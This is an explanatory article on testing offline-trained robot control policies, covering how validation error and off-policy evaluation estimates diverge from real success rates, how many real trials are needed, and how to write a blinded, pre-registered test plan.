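# Testing offline-trained control policies in the real world: how many trials are needed and when to stop early

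## Why a policy trained on logs must still be tried

A control policy is a rule that maps what a controller observes to what it does. A robot arm's policy might map two camera images and the angles of six joints to a set of motor commands, while a chemical plant's might map temperatures and pressures to a valve setting. The policy is now usually a neural network, often trained on logged data, which is a fixed record of what an earlier controller observed, what it did and what happened next. That earlier controller, which may be a person or a program, is called the behaviour policy.

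A trial (also called a "rollout" or "episode") is one complete run of a policy in the real environment, from reset to end. If every step earns a numerical reward, the total is the return. Many robot tests use a coarser measure and record only success or failure. The success rate is then the probability that a trial drawn from the stated conditions succeeds. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that this probability is unknown and that testers can only estimate it from repeated trials. If a policy succeeds in seven of ten trials, the observed fraction is 70%, but the success rate may be much higher or lower.

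There are two main ways to train a policy from logs without running it. Imitation learning treats the logged actions as examples to copy. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains a network to produce an output close to the logged action for each logged observation. This needs no reward, but the behaviour policy must have been good at the task. Offline reinforcement learning also uses the logged rewards and aims to do better than the behaviour policy did. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the goal as finding the policy with the largest expected return in actual use, using only a static dataset. Many offline reinforcement learning methods learn a value function, Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. The policy then favours actions with high values.

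Imitation learning and offline reinforcement learning both give the developer a policy and a score without any trials. For imitation learning, the score is usually a validation error, the average gap between the network's actions and the demonstrator's on demonstrations kept out of training. For offline reinforcement learning, it is usually an estimate of the policy's return. Making this estimate from another policy's data is called off-policy evaluation. In classical offline reinforcement learning, the policy then goes straight into use. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a static, final decision rule, with no later stage in which interaction could correct its errors.

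### How the score and the real result come apart

Validation error measures a policy's error only in situations like those in the logs. Once the policy is running, its own actions determine what it observes next, and it can reach states that the logs do not cover. Levine and colleagues describe this as a problem of answering "what if" questions. To beat the behaviour policy, which generated the logs, a new policy must act differently, and the logs do not show what would have happened if it had.

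For *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), Cowling trained four kinds of imitation policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of a low-cost arm picking up a green ball and dropping it in a basket. He compared their validation errors with their results in 930 real trials. The most common failure was an arm that never left its rest position. No held-out demonstration can contain that failure, because the demonstrator always moved. The recordings also began with a short idle stretch, when holding still was correct, so a policy prone to idling scored well on those frames. The Diffusion Policy models, which generate actions by removing noise from a random sequence, had the lowest validation error in the study but succeeded in 3 of 110 trials. When Cowling cut the idle stretch from the training data, success in four matched cases rose from 2 of 40 trials to 34 of 70.

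Small errors also compound during a trial. Levine and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Ross and others, consider a cloned policy that errs with probability ε at each step on states like those in the logs. Any error may carry the policy into unfamiliar states, where ε no longer applies and it may keep erring until the trial ends. Because this can start at any of the trial's H steps and lead to up to H mistakes, the bound on expected mistakes grows as H²ε. If the developer could run the policy and ask an expert to label the states it reached, the bound would grow only as Hε. For ε = 0.001 and H = 100, H²ε is 10 mistakes and Hε is 0.1.

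The worst case is more severe for machines with continuous actions. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the trial, even when the system damps disturbances by itself and the expert is smooth and consistent. Their proof uses two systems that cannot be distinguished from the demonstrations, and any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the expert well will destabilise one of them. The result covers offline reinforcement learning as well as cloning. However, policies that commit to short sequences of actions can avoid this growth, as can diffusion policies, and sufficiently varied demonstrations also limit it. It is therefore hard to know how much the error will compound on a particular robot without running it.

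Value functions bring a problem of their own. A common training rule, Q-learning, moves the value of each logged action towards the target

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the logged reward, s′ the next state, γ a discount on later rewards, and the maximum runs over every possible next action a′. Many of those actions do not appear in the logs, so their values are extrapolations, some too high and some too low. The maximum picks out the ones that are too high. The inflated figure then enters the target for the state before, and the error spreads backwards through the trial. In ordinary reinforcement learning the policy would try the overrated action, collect a poor reward and lower the estimate. Offline, nothing corrects it.

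*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) measures the effect. Logged actions averaged roughly 0.6 to 0.8 of the largest possible size, while the actions with the highest learned value almost always lay at the edge of the permitted range. *SMAC* (2026) explains that most offline methods counter this by keeping the policy close to the logged actions or by lowering the learned values of unseen ones. These measures reduce the error, but the logs alone are not enough to confirm that they have removed it.

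Choosing among candidates inflates the estimate further. Results depend heavily on the algorithm and its settings, so developers commonly train many policies and keep the one with the highest estimated value, as *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) describes. Suppose 20 candidates are equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the highest estimate will be about 9 points above that policy's true value.

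In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated the assignment of refugees to cities so that no policy could beat random assignment. The standard method, which scores a policy with a model fitted to past data, still reported employment gains of around 60%. They also showed that scoring the policy on a separate part of the data does not always remove this error, because a model can be accurate on past decisions but biased on those a new policy would make. The 60% figure is specific to that problem and does not apply to robots, but any developer who keeps the highest-scoring policy also risks overestimating it.

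*A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier work on offline methods frequently relied on extensive, undocumented runs in the target environment to tune settings. Published scores obtained this way don't show how an untried policy will perform.

The environment may also have changed since the data was logged. Snyder and colleagues tested one policy for cleaning up a spill under two sets of conditions, with 50 trials each. It succeeded in 80% of trials with a white towel and a short blue mug, as in training, but in 28% with a checkered towel and a tall cyan mug. Lighting alone can matter. Cowling's test room was dimmer than the room in his recordings, and one group of policies got the arm moving there in 2 of 50 trials. The same policies did so in 16 of 50 trials in brighter light.

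Finally, the score may measure something other than what the user wants. Validation error usually gives every moment of a task the same weight. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper moving a bottle. Most of the measured error comes from the path through the air, which can vary a good deal without harm, but the outcome depends on the brief grasp. Across 27 policies in the paper's simulations, the rank correlation between validation error and success was −0.61, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with higher success. Among five policies that differed only in the amount of training data, the correlation was +0.90, so policies with higher error tended to succeed more often.

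*GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related fault in the offline scoring of software agents that operate phone and web screens. The score counts only the demonstrated action as correct, even when several others would advance the task. A logged reward can also mislead. If the reward depends on keeping a cup close to its target, a policy can earn a high return by holding the cup above the table and never releasing it.

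### The towel-folding pair

Snyder and colleagues give an example from their experiments with STEP, their statistical test for comparing two policies. They used 300 human demonstrations to train a two-armed robot to fold a red towel, and saved the policy at two points in the same training run. They then ran each version 50 times, ten times from each of five starting arrangements.

| Version | Validation error | Successes in 50 trials |
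|---|---|---|
| After 10,000 training steps | 1.61E-3 | 28 (56%) |
| After 70,000 further steps | 1.35E-3 | 46 (92%) |

The validation error fell by 16% and the failures fell from 22 to 4, so in this case the errors ranked the two versions correctly. That fits the results of Huang and colleagues, whose rankings were also correct when only the length of training varied. But a developer could not have learned from the two errors that the first version fails nearly half the time, or that the second might be fit for use.

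Validation error may not even rank different kinds of policy correctly. Cowling compared two pretrained models, SmolVLA and π0.5, each trained on 200 demonstrations and scored over the same number of future steps. Their validation errors were nearly equal, at 4.98 for SmolVLA and 5.11 for π0.5, but on the robot SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of trials and π0.5 in 73%. Among trials in which the arm started at all, the rates were 71% and 73%, so almost the whole difference came from the arm failing to start, which the validation data could not contain. This evidence comes from one task on one arm, so it cannot show how often such reversals happen elsewhere, but it does show that a developer cannot rule one out from the logs.

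### Four questions for a tester

Trials, then, are unavoidable, but how many a tester needs depends on what the tester wants to know.

Often the tester needs to know whether a policy is good enough. The tester sets a pass mark, the success rate that the policy must be shown to exceed, and compares the policy's unknown rate with that known number. A few trials will be enough if the policy is far better than the mark, but the test may take hundreds if the policy is only slightly better.

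A factory that already has a working controller will want to know whether the new policy is better than the one in use. Both success rates are unknown and chance affects both results, so it generally takes more trials to establish a gap of a given size between two policies than between one policy and a fixed target.

A developer choosing the best of a dozen trained candidates is more likely to be misled by luck than one testing a single policy, because each extra candidate is another chance for a lucky score. If ten policies all have a success rate of 70% and each gets ten trials, the probability that at least one of them succeeds 9 or 10 times is about 80%. But the developer can drop weak candidates early and loses little by choosing wrongly between two that are nearly equal.

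Anyone budgeting for a year's breakages needs to know exactly how good the policy is. Cowling puts the uncertainty of a rate from ten trials at about 15 percentage points either way. For a policy that succeeds about half the time, that is one standard error, and a 95% interval is roughly twice as wide. Halving the width takes about four times as many trials.

### What a run of successes can prove

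Suppose one policy succeeds in 10 of 10 trials and another in 200 of 200. Both have an observed success rate of 100%, but the second result is much stronger evidence of reliability. A policy with a true success rate of 74% would still succeed in ten straight trials about one time in twenty, since 0.74^10 is about 0.05. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the first policy's success rate is at least 74%. The same calculation gives at least 98.5% for the second.

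"95% confidence" means that a tester who used this method repeatedly would set the lower limit too high at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this particular policy has a 95% probability of being good, because that probability also depends on what share of the policies tested are good.

A false approval, or Type I error, occurs when a test passes a policy that does not exceed the pass mark. The power of a test is the probability that it passes a policy that does exceed the mark. With a pass mark of 90%, three possible rules compare as follows.

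| Rule for passing | Chance that a 90% policy passes (false approval) | Chance that a 99% policy passes (power) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 successes in 10 trials | 35% | 90% |
| 200 successes in 200 trials | below one in a billion | 13% |
| At least 190 successes in 200 trials | 0.8% | above 99.9% |

The ten-trial test approves about a third of the policies that only just meet the required success rate. Requiring 200 successes without a failure almost eliminates false approvals, but it rejects an excellent policy 87% of the time. Allowing up to ten failures in 200 trials keeps the risk of both mistakes low, which no rule based on ten trials can do for these two policies.

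## What the logs can show before the first trial

Off-policy evaluation (OPE) uses logged trials to estimate a new policy's average return, which equals its success rate if a trial earns 1 for success and 0 for failure. There are four main methods. A tester can reweight the logged trials, fit a value function for the new policy, combine those two, or build a model of the environment and run the policy inside it. All four depend on whether the logs contain the situations the new policy would encounter.

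### Reweighting the logged trials

Importance sampling keeps the logged outcomes and changes how much each one counts. For a logged trial of H steps, the weight is

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / μ(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_H|s_H) / μ(a_H|s_H)],

where π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy takes action a in state s, and μ(a|s) is the same probability for the behaviour policy. The tester multiplies each trial's return by its weight and averages over all n trials. The physics of the environment affects both policies' chances of producing a given trial equally, so it cancels out of the ratio and the tester needs no model of it.

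The estimate is correct on average if the tester knows μ exactly and μ gives some probability to every action that π might take. Robot logs often meet neither condition. Logs of a human operator contain no action probabilities, and *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi et al., 2021) notes that a controller mixing learned and hand-written rules often has none either. Testers usually estimate μ by behaviour cloning instead. Even then, a deterministic policy with continuous motor commands almost never outputs exactly the logged command, so practically every weight is zero.

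The method fails on long trials even when actions are discrete. Suppose a deterministic policy agrees with the logged action 80% of the time at each step, independently of the other steps. A trial's weight falls to zero at the first disagreement, so the expected share of trials with any weight shrinks by a fifth with each step, and the estimate depends only on the trials that remain.

| Steps | Share of logged trials still matching | Expected matches in 10,000 trials | Weight of each match |
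|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 1,074 | 9.3 |
| 20 | 1.2% | 115 | 87 |
| 30 | 0.12% | 12 | 808 |
| 50 | 0.0014% | 0.14 | 70,000 |

If each logged action has a 0.8 chance of matching the policy's choice, only 0.8^50 of the 50-step trials, about 1.4 in 100,000, follow the policy throughout. With 10,000 logged trials, there is an 87% chance that none does, in which case the estimated success rate is zero. If exactly one matches and it succeeded, it gets a weight of about 70,000, so the estimated success rate is 70,000 / 10,000, or 700%. Averaging the estimates from many such sets of logs would give the right rate, but the tester has only one set.

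Step-wise importance sampling multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step, so the upper rows of the table apply to early rewards. This does not help if the only reward comes at the end. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n keeps the estimate between 0 and 1, but a single matching trial can then determine it. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) reviews proofs that the required data can grow exponentially with trial length, and that no method avoids this in large state spaces without further assumptions. One such assumption is that both policies often visit the same limited set of states. The tester can then replace the long product of ratios with the ratio of how often each policy visits a state at a given step, and the error grows only polynomially with trial length. A robot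 that observes camera images rarely sees exactly the same state twice, so a fitted function has to estimate that ratio.

### Fitted values, learned models and the combination

Fitted Q-evaluation works backwards from the end of the trial. It trains a function Q(s, a) to predict the reward still to come if the new policy takes over after action a. The training target for each logged step is

r + Q(s′, π(s′)).

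This target uses the new policy's next action, π(s′), where Q-learning uses the highest-valued action, so it isn't inherently biased toward overrated actions. But π(s′) may still be missing from the logs, in which case its value is extrapolated. The final estimate is the average Q at the starting states.

The method needs coverage, meaning that the logs contain the states and actions the new policy reaches. It also needs a family of functions rich enough to represent the result of every backward step. Yin and colleagues show that if the family is too limited, a bias remains that more data will not remove. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) describes a related check for value functions, which measures how far the fitted values are from their targets on logged steps held out of the fit. Errors that grow towards the start of the trial suggest that the family is too limited.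 But the check uses only logged actions, so it can't detect a wrong value for an action nobody took.

A learned model predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. The tester runs the new policy inside the model and averages the returns. A hand-built simulator can serve the same purpose, but it has errors of its own. Small errors accumulate over the simulated trial. A bound that Yin and colleagues quote limits the error in the return to H² times the model's largest one-step error in the next-state probabilities, where H is the number of steps. With 50 steps, rewards of at most 1 and a largest error of 0.001, the estimated return could be off by up to 2.5, when the maximum return is 50. But that largest error also covers situations outside the logs. If no bottle slips in the logs, there is no reason to expect an error as small as 0.001 when one does.

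Doubly robust estimation starts from a fitted Q and uses importance weights to correct it. For each logged trial it computes

V(s₁) + Σₜ w₁:ₜ · [rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)],

where V(s) is the average of Q over the new policy's actions and w₁:ₜ is the product of the ratios up to step t. The bracket is the gap between what happened at a step and what Q predicted. If Q is right, the brackets average to zero and wrong weights do no harm. If the weights are right, the corrections cancel the errors in Q. For single-step decisions, Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*, treat it as the natural default.

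Over 50 steps, the corrections use the same weights as in the table above. They are well supported at step 10 but nearly worthless at step 50, so Yin and colleagues list the same exponential growth of error as for plain importance sampling. In *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas and Brunskill extended the estimator and often obtained mean squared errors orders of magnitude lower than those of earlier methods. No version of the estimator protects against error when both Q and the weights are wrong.

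| Method | What it needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Exact action probabilities; overlap at every step | Enormous variance in long trials |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | Coverage; a rich enough function family | A confident but biased value |
| Learned model | Accuracy wherever the new policy goes | Errors that accumulate over the trial |
| Doubly robust | Either correct weights or a correct Q | High variance in long trials; bias if both are wrong |

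Yin and colleagues show that in problems with few states and actions, fitted Q-evaluation and the learned model give the same statistically optimal estimate. In these problems, the choice between them matters less than the logs' coverage.

All four methods can also go wrong if the operator reacted to something the logs omit. Steier gives the example of a doctor whose choice of treatment depends on an impression that never enters the chart. The same problem arises if a robot operator squeezes harder on feeling an object slip, but the logs record only images. Hard squeezing then appears to go with dropped objects. The tester can assume a limit on this hidden influence and compute the range of returns consistent with that limit, but the limit has to come from outside the data.

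### Checking coverage

The effective sample size expresses uneven weights as an equivalent number of equally weighted trials:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

ESS equals n when all the weights are equal and is close to 1 when one weight dominates. In the 80% example, every matching trial has the same weight, so ESS is the number of matches. Reaching an ESS of 200 would take about 14 million logged trials of 50 steps.

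Steier uses such measures in a check that a policy must pass before use. The check runs the policy in a learned model and, at each step, trains a classifier to distinguish the resulting state-action pairs from the logged ones. The classifier's output gives an estimated weight for each pair. Because each weight concerns only one step, this avoids the 50-step product. The check also uses leverage scores, which are close to 1 when a data point is almost the only evidence about its combination of features. Steier's thresholds are practical defaults that aren't derived from theory. The survey illustrates them with a policy for a 10-by-10 grid and 5,000 logged episodes of random movement.

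| Measure | Threshold | With the logs alone | After 200 further episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest ESS at any step | at least 200 | 74 | 312 |
| 99th-percentile weight | at most 30 | 115 | 21 |
| 95th-percentile leverage | at most 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.42 |

The 5,000 random episodes fail all three tests because a trained policy mostly follows paths that random movement rarely takes. The 200 further episodes come from running the candidate with occasional random actions. On a robot, these would be 200 real trials, enough on their own to measure that slightly randomised policy's success rate to within about 7 percentage points. In this example, the gate shows that the logs are inadequate, but fixing them requires the real trials that the tester hoped to avoid.

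The gate also has two weaknesses. If the learned model wrongly predicts which states the candidate policy will visit, the classifier checks the wrong states. The procedure caps extreme weights before measuring them, so with a cap of 30 or less, every candidate would pass the second test.

### A lower bound as a gate

A policy can perform poorly even when the logs cover it well, so the tester also needs a lower confidence bound on its return, and should advance the policy only if that bound exceeds a chosen floor. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows how to compute such a bound from importance-weighted returns. A few of these weighted returns can be enormous, which can make the bound too loose to be useful. In the paper's version of the mountain-car problem, where a weak engine must push a car out of a valley, trials lasted 20 steps and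 the largest possible weighted return was above a billion. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that depends on this maximum, gave a 95% lower limit of −5,831,000 for a return that can't be below 0.

They solved this by capping the weighted returns. Capping never raises the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. A low cap discards real return and a high one brings back the huge range of values, so they chose the cap using a twentieth of the data and computed the bound from the rest. With 100,000 trials the bound was 0.154, close to the estimated return of 0.191.

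The bound remains valid even if the behaviour policy never takes some of the new policy's actions. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so the missing trials could only have added to the average. Poor coverage therefore makes the bound too low to be useful, but not falsely high. The guarantee assumes that the logged action probabilities are correct.

This method can require a lot of logged data. In a second experiment, on a simulator fitted to a large company's web traffic, a policy chose between two classes of advertisement 20 times per user. The old policy earned 0.0765 clicks per user and the new one 0.086. Thomas and colleagues needed 2 million logged sequences to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better. If clicks are roughly independent and the old policy's rate is known, a direct test of the new policy would have needed about 6,000 sequences for an 80% chance of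 showing the same, several hundred times fewer than the logged data required.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, builds the bound into training. The user sets a performance floor and an error rate δ, and the algorithm returns a policy that falls below the floor with probability at most δ. A developer who computes bounds for many candidates separately must divide the total error rate among them. With 20 candidates and a total error rate of 5%, each candidate needs a 99.75% confidence bound.

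*Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) describes the 2015 bound as unusable in fields with little data, such as robotics, and proposes approximate bounds. Its basic method draws many random resamples of the logs, fits a model of the environment to each, runs the policy in every model and takes a low percentile of the results as the bound. Other methods derive intervals from value functions. *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) derives a bound from fitted Q-evaluation with linear functions, and *CoinDICE* (2020) computes upper and lower bounds without multiplying weights along a trial. All these methods need far less data than the 2015 bound, but they lose its exact guarantee and rely on assumptions about the model or the function family. For example, if every resampled model makes the same mistake about a slipping bottle, the interval will be narrow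 but wrong.

### How accurate the estimates have been

Fu and colleagues built the DOPE benchmark to compare OPE methods on simulated control tasks. Each task has fixed logs and 10 to 96 policies, and they measured each policy's true return over at least 1,000 runs. They score a method by its absolute error, the rank correlation between estimated and true returns, and regret, which is the gap in true return between the best policy overall and the best among the method's top-ranked policies. In half of the benchmark, the logs cover the task well and the policies were trained on those same logs. In the other half, the data includes human demonstrations and random movement, and the policies were trained separately in the simulator. A typical robot project falls between the two because its policy is trained on the logs used to score it, but those logs are narrow. Learned models have since improved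 on the original methods, and *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) describes one family, energy-based transition models, as the state of the art on the benchmark.

Estimates from logs rank policies much more reliably when the policies stay close to the behaviour policy that produced the logs. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) ranked policies with fitted Q-evaluation. For two training methods that keep the policy close to the behaviour policy, the rank correlation exceeded 0.9 on most tasks. For D4PG, which has no such constraint, it was quite low on the hardest locomotion tasks. Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the 2020 study substantially overestimated returns in several domains and needed online runs to tune the evaluation. Estimates can therefore rank candidates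 correctly but misjudge whether any of them reaches a pass mark.

The best-known result from real robots also concerns ranking. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) scored grasping policies by how well their Q-functions separated successful from failed attempts in the logs. Across 15 models, this score had a rank correlation of 0.94 with real-world success, compared with 0.48 for the models' training error. In one comparison, a policy trained only in simulation succeeded in 36% of real grasps, and its Q-values separated successes from failures poorly. After further training on 5,000 real grasps, it succeeded in 84%, and the separation was wider.

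The 0.94 correlation comes from policies whose real success rates ranged from 17% to 91%, which are much easier to rank than policies between 80% and 90%. With 15 models, a 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly 0.8 to 0.98. The score also requires a Q-function, which a cloned policy lacks, and it does not estimate the success rate. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the closely related "soft" version of the score ranked policies less well than fitted Q-evaluation on nearly every simulated task.

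### Knowing when to trust an estimate

Without real trials, a tester cannot compute these correlations for a new robot and needs evidence from the logs that an estimate is reliable. Fellows and colleagues argue that most OPE intervals do not provide it, because they are valid only if the modelling assumptions hold. Their method, SOReL, trains a set of environment models that fit the logs but can differ elsewhere. It then trains a policy across the set and runs it in each model. The median return is the estimate, and the spread shows how much the models' predictions differ. On simulated locomotion benchmarks, the average absolute error was less than a quarter of that of fitted Q-evaluation, and the true return fell within the predicted range once they had calibrated the models offline. They have shown this only in simulation, and only for policies that SOReL trains itself. Models fitted to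 the same logs can also make similar predictions that are wrong, particularly about contact and friction that the logs never recorded.

Developers can instead make the policy easier to evaluate. In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2025) did this for medical treatment by fitting a decision tree to doctors' past choices and allowing the new policy only the k most common treatments in each patient state. A larger k keeps the policy closer to current practice and raises the effective sample size. In the 50-step example, if the permitted actions include 99% of logged choices at each step instead of 80%, 61% of logged trials remain usable instead of 1.4 in 100,000. On data from rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis, the resulting policies had higher estimated value than current practice, while the estimates for policies from offline reinforcement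 learning varied too much to be informative. But restricting the policy to common actions rules out good actions that few people have tried.

Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum (2025), in *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, put evaluation error into the training objective:

maximise (expected return) − β × (mean squared error of the estimated return).

They proved that with a fixed evaluator, raising β never increases either the evaluation error or the return, so a policy that is easier to evaluate may perform worse. To reduce this trade-off, they trained the evaluator together with the policy. The evaluator predicts the policy's return in full use from its results in a small set of test scenarios. In six simulated environments, joint training reduced evaluation error while returns stayed competitive. It took 10 million interactions with each environment, so the method does not yet apply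 to a policy that must be trained from logs alone. A developer with a good simulator could use the method there first, but the simulator's errors would carry over to the evaluator.

### What to decide from the logs

Logs are most useful for rejecting candidates. If an upper bound on a policy's return lies below the pass mark, the tester can reject the policy without a trial. A low point estimate can justify the same decision when there are plenty of other candidates, since a mistaken rejection loses one candidate but doesn't damage a robot. A low lower bound is not a reason to reject a policy, because poor coverage in the logs produces one even for an excellent policy.

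Alves and colleagues treat OPE as a way to screen policies, not as a guarantee of how they will rank in use. For robots, the tester can use OPE estimates to decide which surviving candidates to try first and to help plan the number of trials. Each estimate can also serve as a prior, a starting guess about a candidate's success rate that real trials then correct. The tester should not add the estimate to the count of real successes, because a biased estimate would then raise the risk of false approval. Coverage checks also list the states that the candidate is likely to reach but that are missing from the logs, and the first cautious trials should test those states.

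A lower bound computed from the logs could replace trials only if the behaviour policy chose at random with recorded probabilities, the environment has not changed since, each trial involves few decisions, and the bound exceeds the pass mark after allowing for every candidate considered. Suppose a sorting machine has logged 4,000 trials in which it chose uniformly at random among four grips. A new deterministic policy would choose the same grip in about 1,000 of them, and these count in full as trials of that policy. With two such choices per trial, about 250 trials would match, and with five, about 4 would. Logs alone could therefore be enough to pass a machine that makes one or two randomised choices per item, but not a robot arm that issues 50 continuous commands per trial and was trained on a few hundred human demonstrations.

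## Writing the test plan

The tester should write down what will count as a pass before running the first trial, because anyone who has already seen some results can pick a definition of success, a set of conditions or a stopping point that favours the outcome they want.

### What to fix before the first trial

The plan starts by specifying the exact version of the policy, which includes more than the network's weights. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) tested robot policies trained on hundreds of tasks at the Toyota Research Institute. The policies ran at 10 steps per second and predicted 16 actions at a time, of which the robot carried out eight before the next prediction. Changing either setting could change the success rate, so the tester should freeze both, as well as the weights, the camera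 calibration and the constants that convert the network's outputs into movements.

Trials used to tune the policy cannot count towards the test. *Restoring the Right Stream*, a simulation study, used 280 episodes partly for development, then froze its thresholds and statistical rules before anyone saw results from 1,120 new task instances. It treats the 280 episodes only as descriptive evidence.

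The next part of the plan is the success criterion. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and tip the cup over while putting it down. Two called it a failure and one a success. A better criterion would require the robot to pour out all the ice and put the cup back without tipping it over. They recommend that the person who designed the behaviour write the criterion and that someone else score the trials, which makes gaps in the wording easier to find.

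The criterion also needs a rule for ending a trial. Operators in the Toyota study stopped a trial only when the robot had succeeded, behaved dangerously, or made no progress for a while. Barreiros and colleagues later applied their simulator's fixed time limit to recordings of the same trials. Under that limit, one policy's success rate at turning a mug upright fell from 84% to 46%.

The pass mark should be the lowest success rate at which the policy is worth using, and it means little unless the plan also states the test conditions. Barreiros and colleagues point out that a tester can easily raise or lower success rates by changing the difficulty of the task. They aimed for rates near 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to detect. A tester approving a single policy should instead use the mix of conditions expected in service.

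The tolerated error rates should depend on the cost of each wrong decision. Let q be the share of candidates that deserve to pass, α the probability of approving a bad policy and β the probability of rejecting a good one. The expected cost of wrong decisions per candidate is

(1 − q) · α · (cost of a false approval) + q · β · (cost of a false rejection).

Suppose the pass mark is 80% and the tester can run up to 50 trials. A false approval would cost $100,000 in damaged goods, and a false rejection $10,000 in unnecessary retraining. Suppose also that half the candidate policies succeed 95% of the time and the other half succeed exactly 80% of the time, which is the pass mark, where false approval is most likely.

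| Failures allowed in 50 trials | False approval (α) | False rejection (β) | Expected cost per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6% | 24.0% | $1,480 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 10.4% | $1,440 |
| 5 | 4.8% | 3.8% | $2,590 |
| 6 | 10.3% | 1.2% | $5,230 |

Allowing four failures costs least. The customary 5% limit on false approvals would allow five failures, at nearly twice the cost. If a false approval and a false rejection each cost $10,000, allowing five would cost least. q is usually a guess, so the tester should try other values. In this example, allowing four is still best if 80% of candidates are good, but three is better if only 20% are.

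When a test compares several policies, the plan must also state how the comparisons share the total error rate. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking method that transfers the error allowance of settled comparisons to those still undecided, but the tester must fix the rule for these transfers before collecting any data.

The maximum number of trials depends on the pass mark, the error rates and the budget. As Snyder and colleagues explain, a tester who gets an unclear result from a fixed-size test cannot add more trials and test again without losing the error guarantee. Adding trials in this way requires a test designed for repeated looks at the data.

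The plan must also define the conditions the claim covers, such as the objects, starting positions, lighting and robots. Barreiros and colleagues tested policies separately under normal conditions, on robot stations missing from the task's training data, and with unfamiliar objects and clutter. Passing one of these tests does not show that a policy would pass the others.

### Running the trials

Trials can support a claim about a range of conditions only if they sample that range. The tester lists the factors that vary, gives each value a probability that matches expected use, and draws all the starting conditions at random before the first trial. A tester who arranges each scene by hand on the day may gradually favour layouts where the policy succeeds.

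*Mulligan* (2026), a study of data collection on real robots, used 50 starting states from a scrambled Sobol sequence, a randomised set of points that covers a range more evenly than independent draws. This even coverage makes the estimated average success rate less variable. None of the 50 had been a starting state for data collection. The usual formulas no longer apply if the tester chooses later conditions in response to earlier results.

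A tester comparing policies should alternate between them. In their real-world trials, Barreiros and colleagues ran every policy once, in random order, from one starting condition before the operator set up the next. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) used a similar scheme so that changes in lighting, wear and the operator's attention would affect all policies about equally. A tester with only one candidate can mix in some trials of an older policy with a known success rate to check the equipment.

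The people who reset the scene, end the trial and score it should not know which policy is running. Someone who hopes the new policy will win may place a cup more carefully, or wait longer before declaring a failure. *Being-H0.7* (2026) ran all policies through one server that hid their identity from the operator. In *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026), software selected policies from a shuffled queue and identified them by alias, and operators could take breaks between groups of policies to limit fatigue. *RoboDojo* (2026) had three people independently score a recording of each trial and averaged their scores. Developers could appeal scoring errors.

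Blinding is rarely perfect, because an operator may recognise a policy from the way it moves. If only one policy is being tested, its identity can't be hidden, but the scorer can still judge each trial without knowing the running total.

To reset a scene, operators in the Toyota study compared the live camera image with an overlay of the intended layout and moved objects until the two matched. Barreiros and colleagues found that the overlay worked well for objects close to the table but distorted tall ones. Operators sometimes misplaced objects, used similar but incorrect ones, or left some out. Food, liquids and anything the robot cuts are especially hard to restore.

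If testers can't reproduce a layout, they should exclude it before scoring. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) did this with five blocks of trials in which a pot lid started on a mat, leaving 28 blocks and 420 trials. Its results therefore don't cover that starting position.

### Aborted and assisted trials

Once a policy has taken control of the robot, the tester needs to record an outcome for the trial. The trial is a failure if the operator stops the robot to prevent a collision. It is also a failure if a person pushes an object back within reach, unless the plan permits such help and limits it. A power cut has nothing to do with the policy, so the tester can void a trial interrupted by one and repeat it from the same starting condition.

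It is sometimes unclear whether the policy caused a trial to stop. When an arm trips its force limit, for example, a sensor may be faulty or the policy may have pressed too hard. Such a trial should count as a failure unless the logs show that the policy was not responsible, and the person deciding should not know which policy was running.

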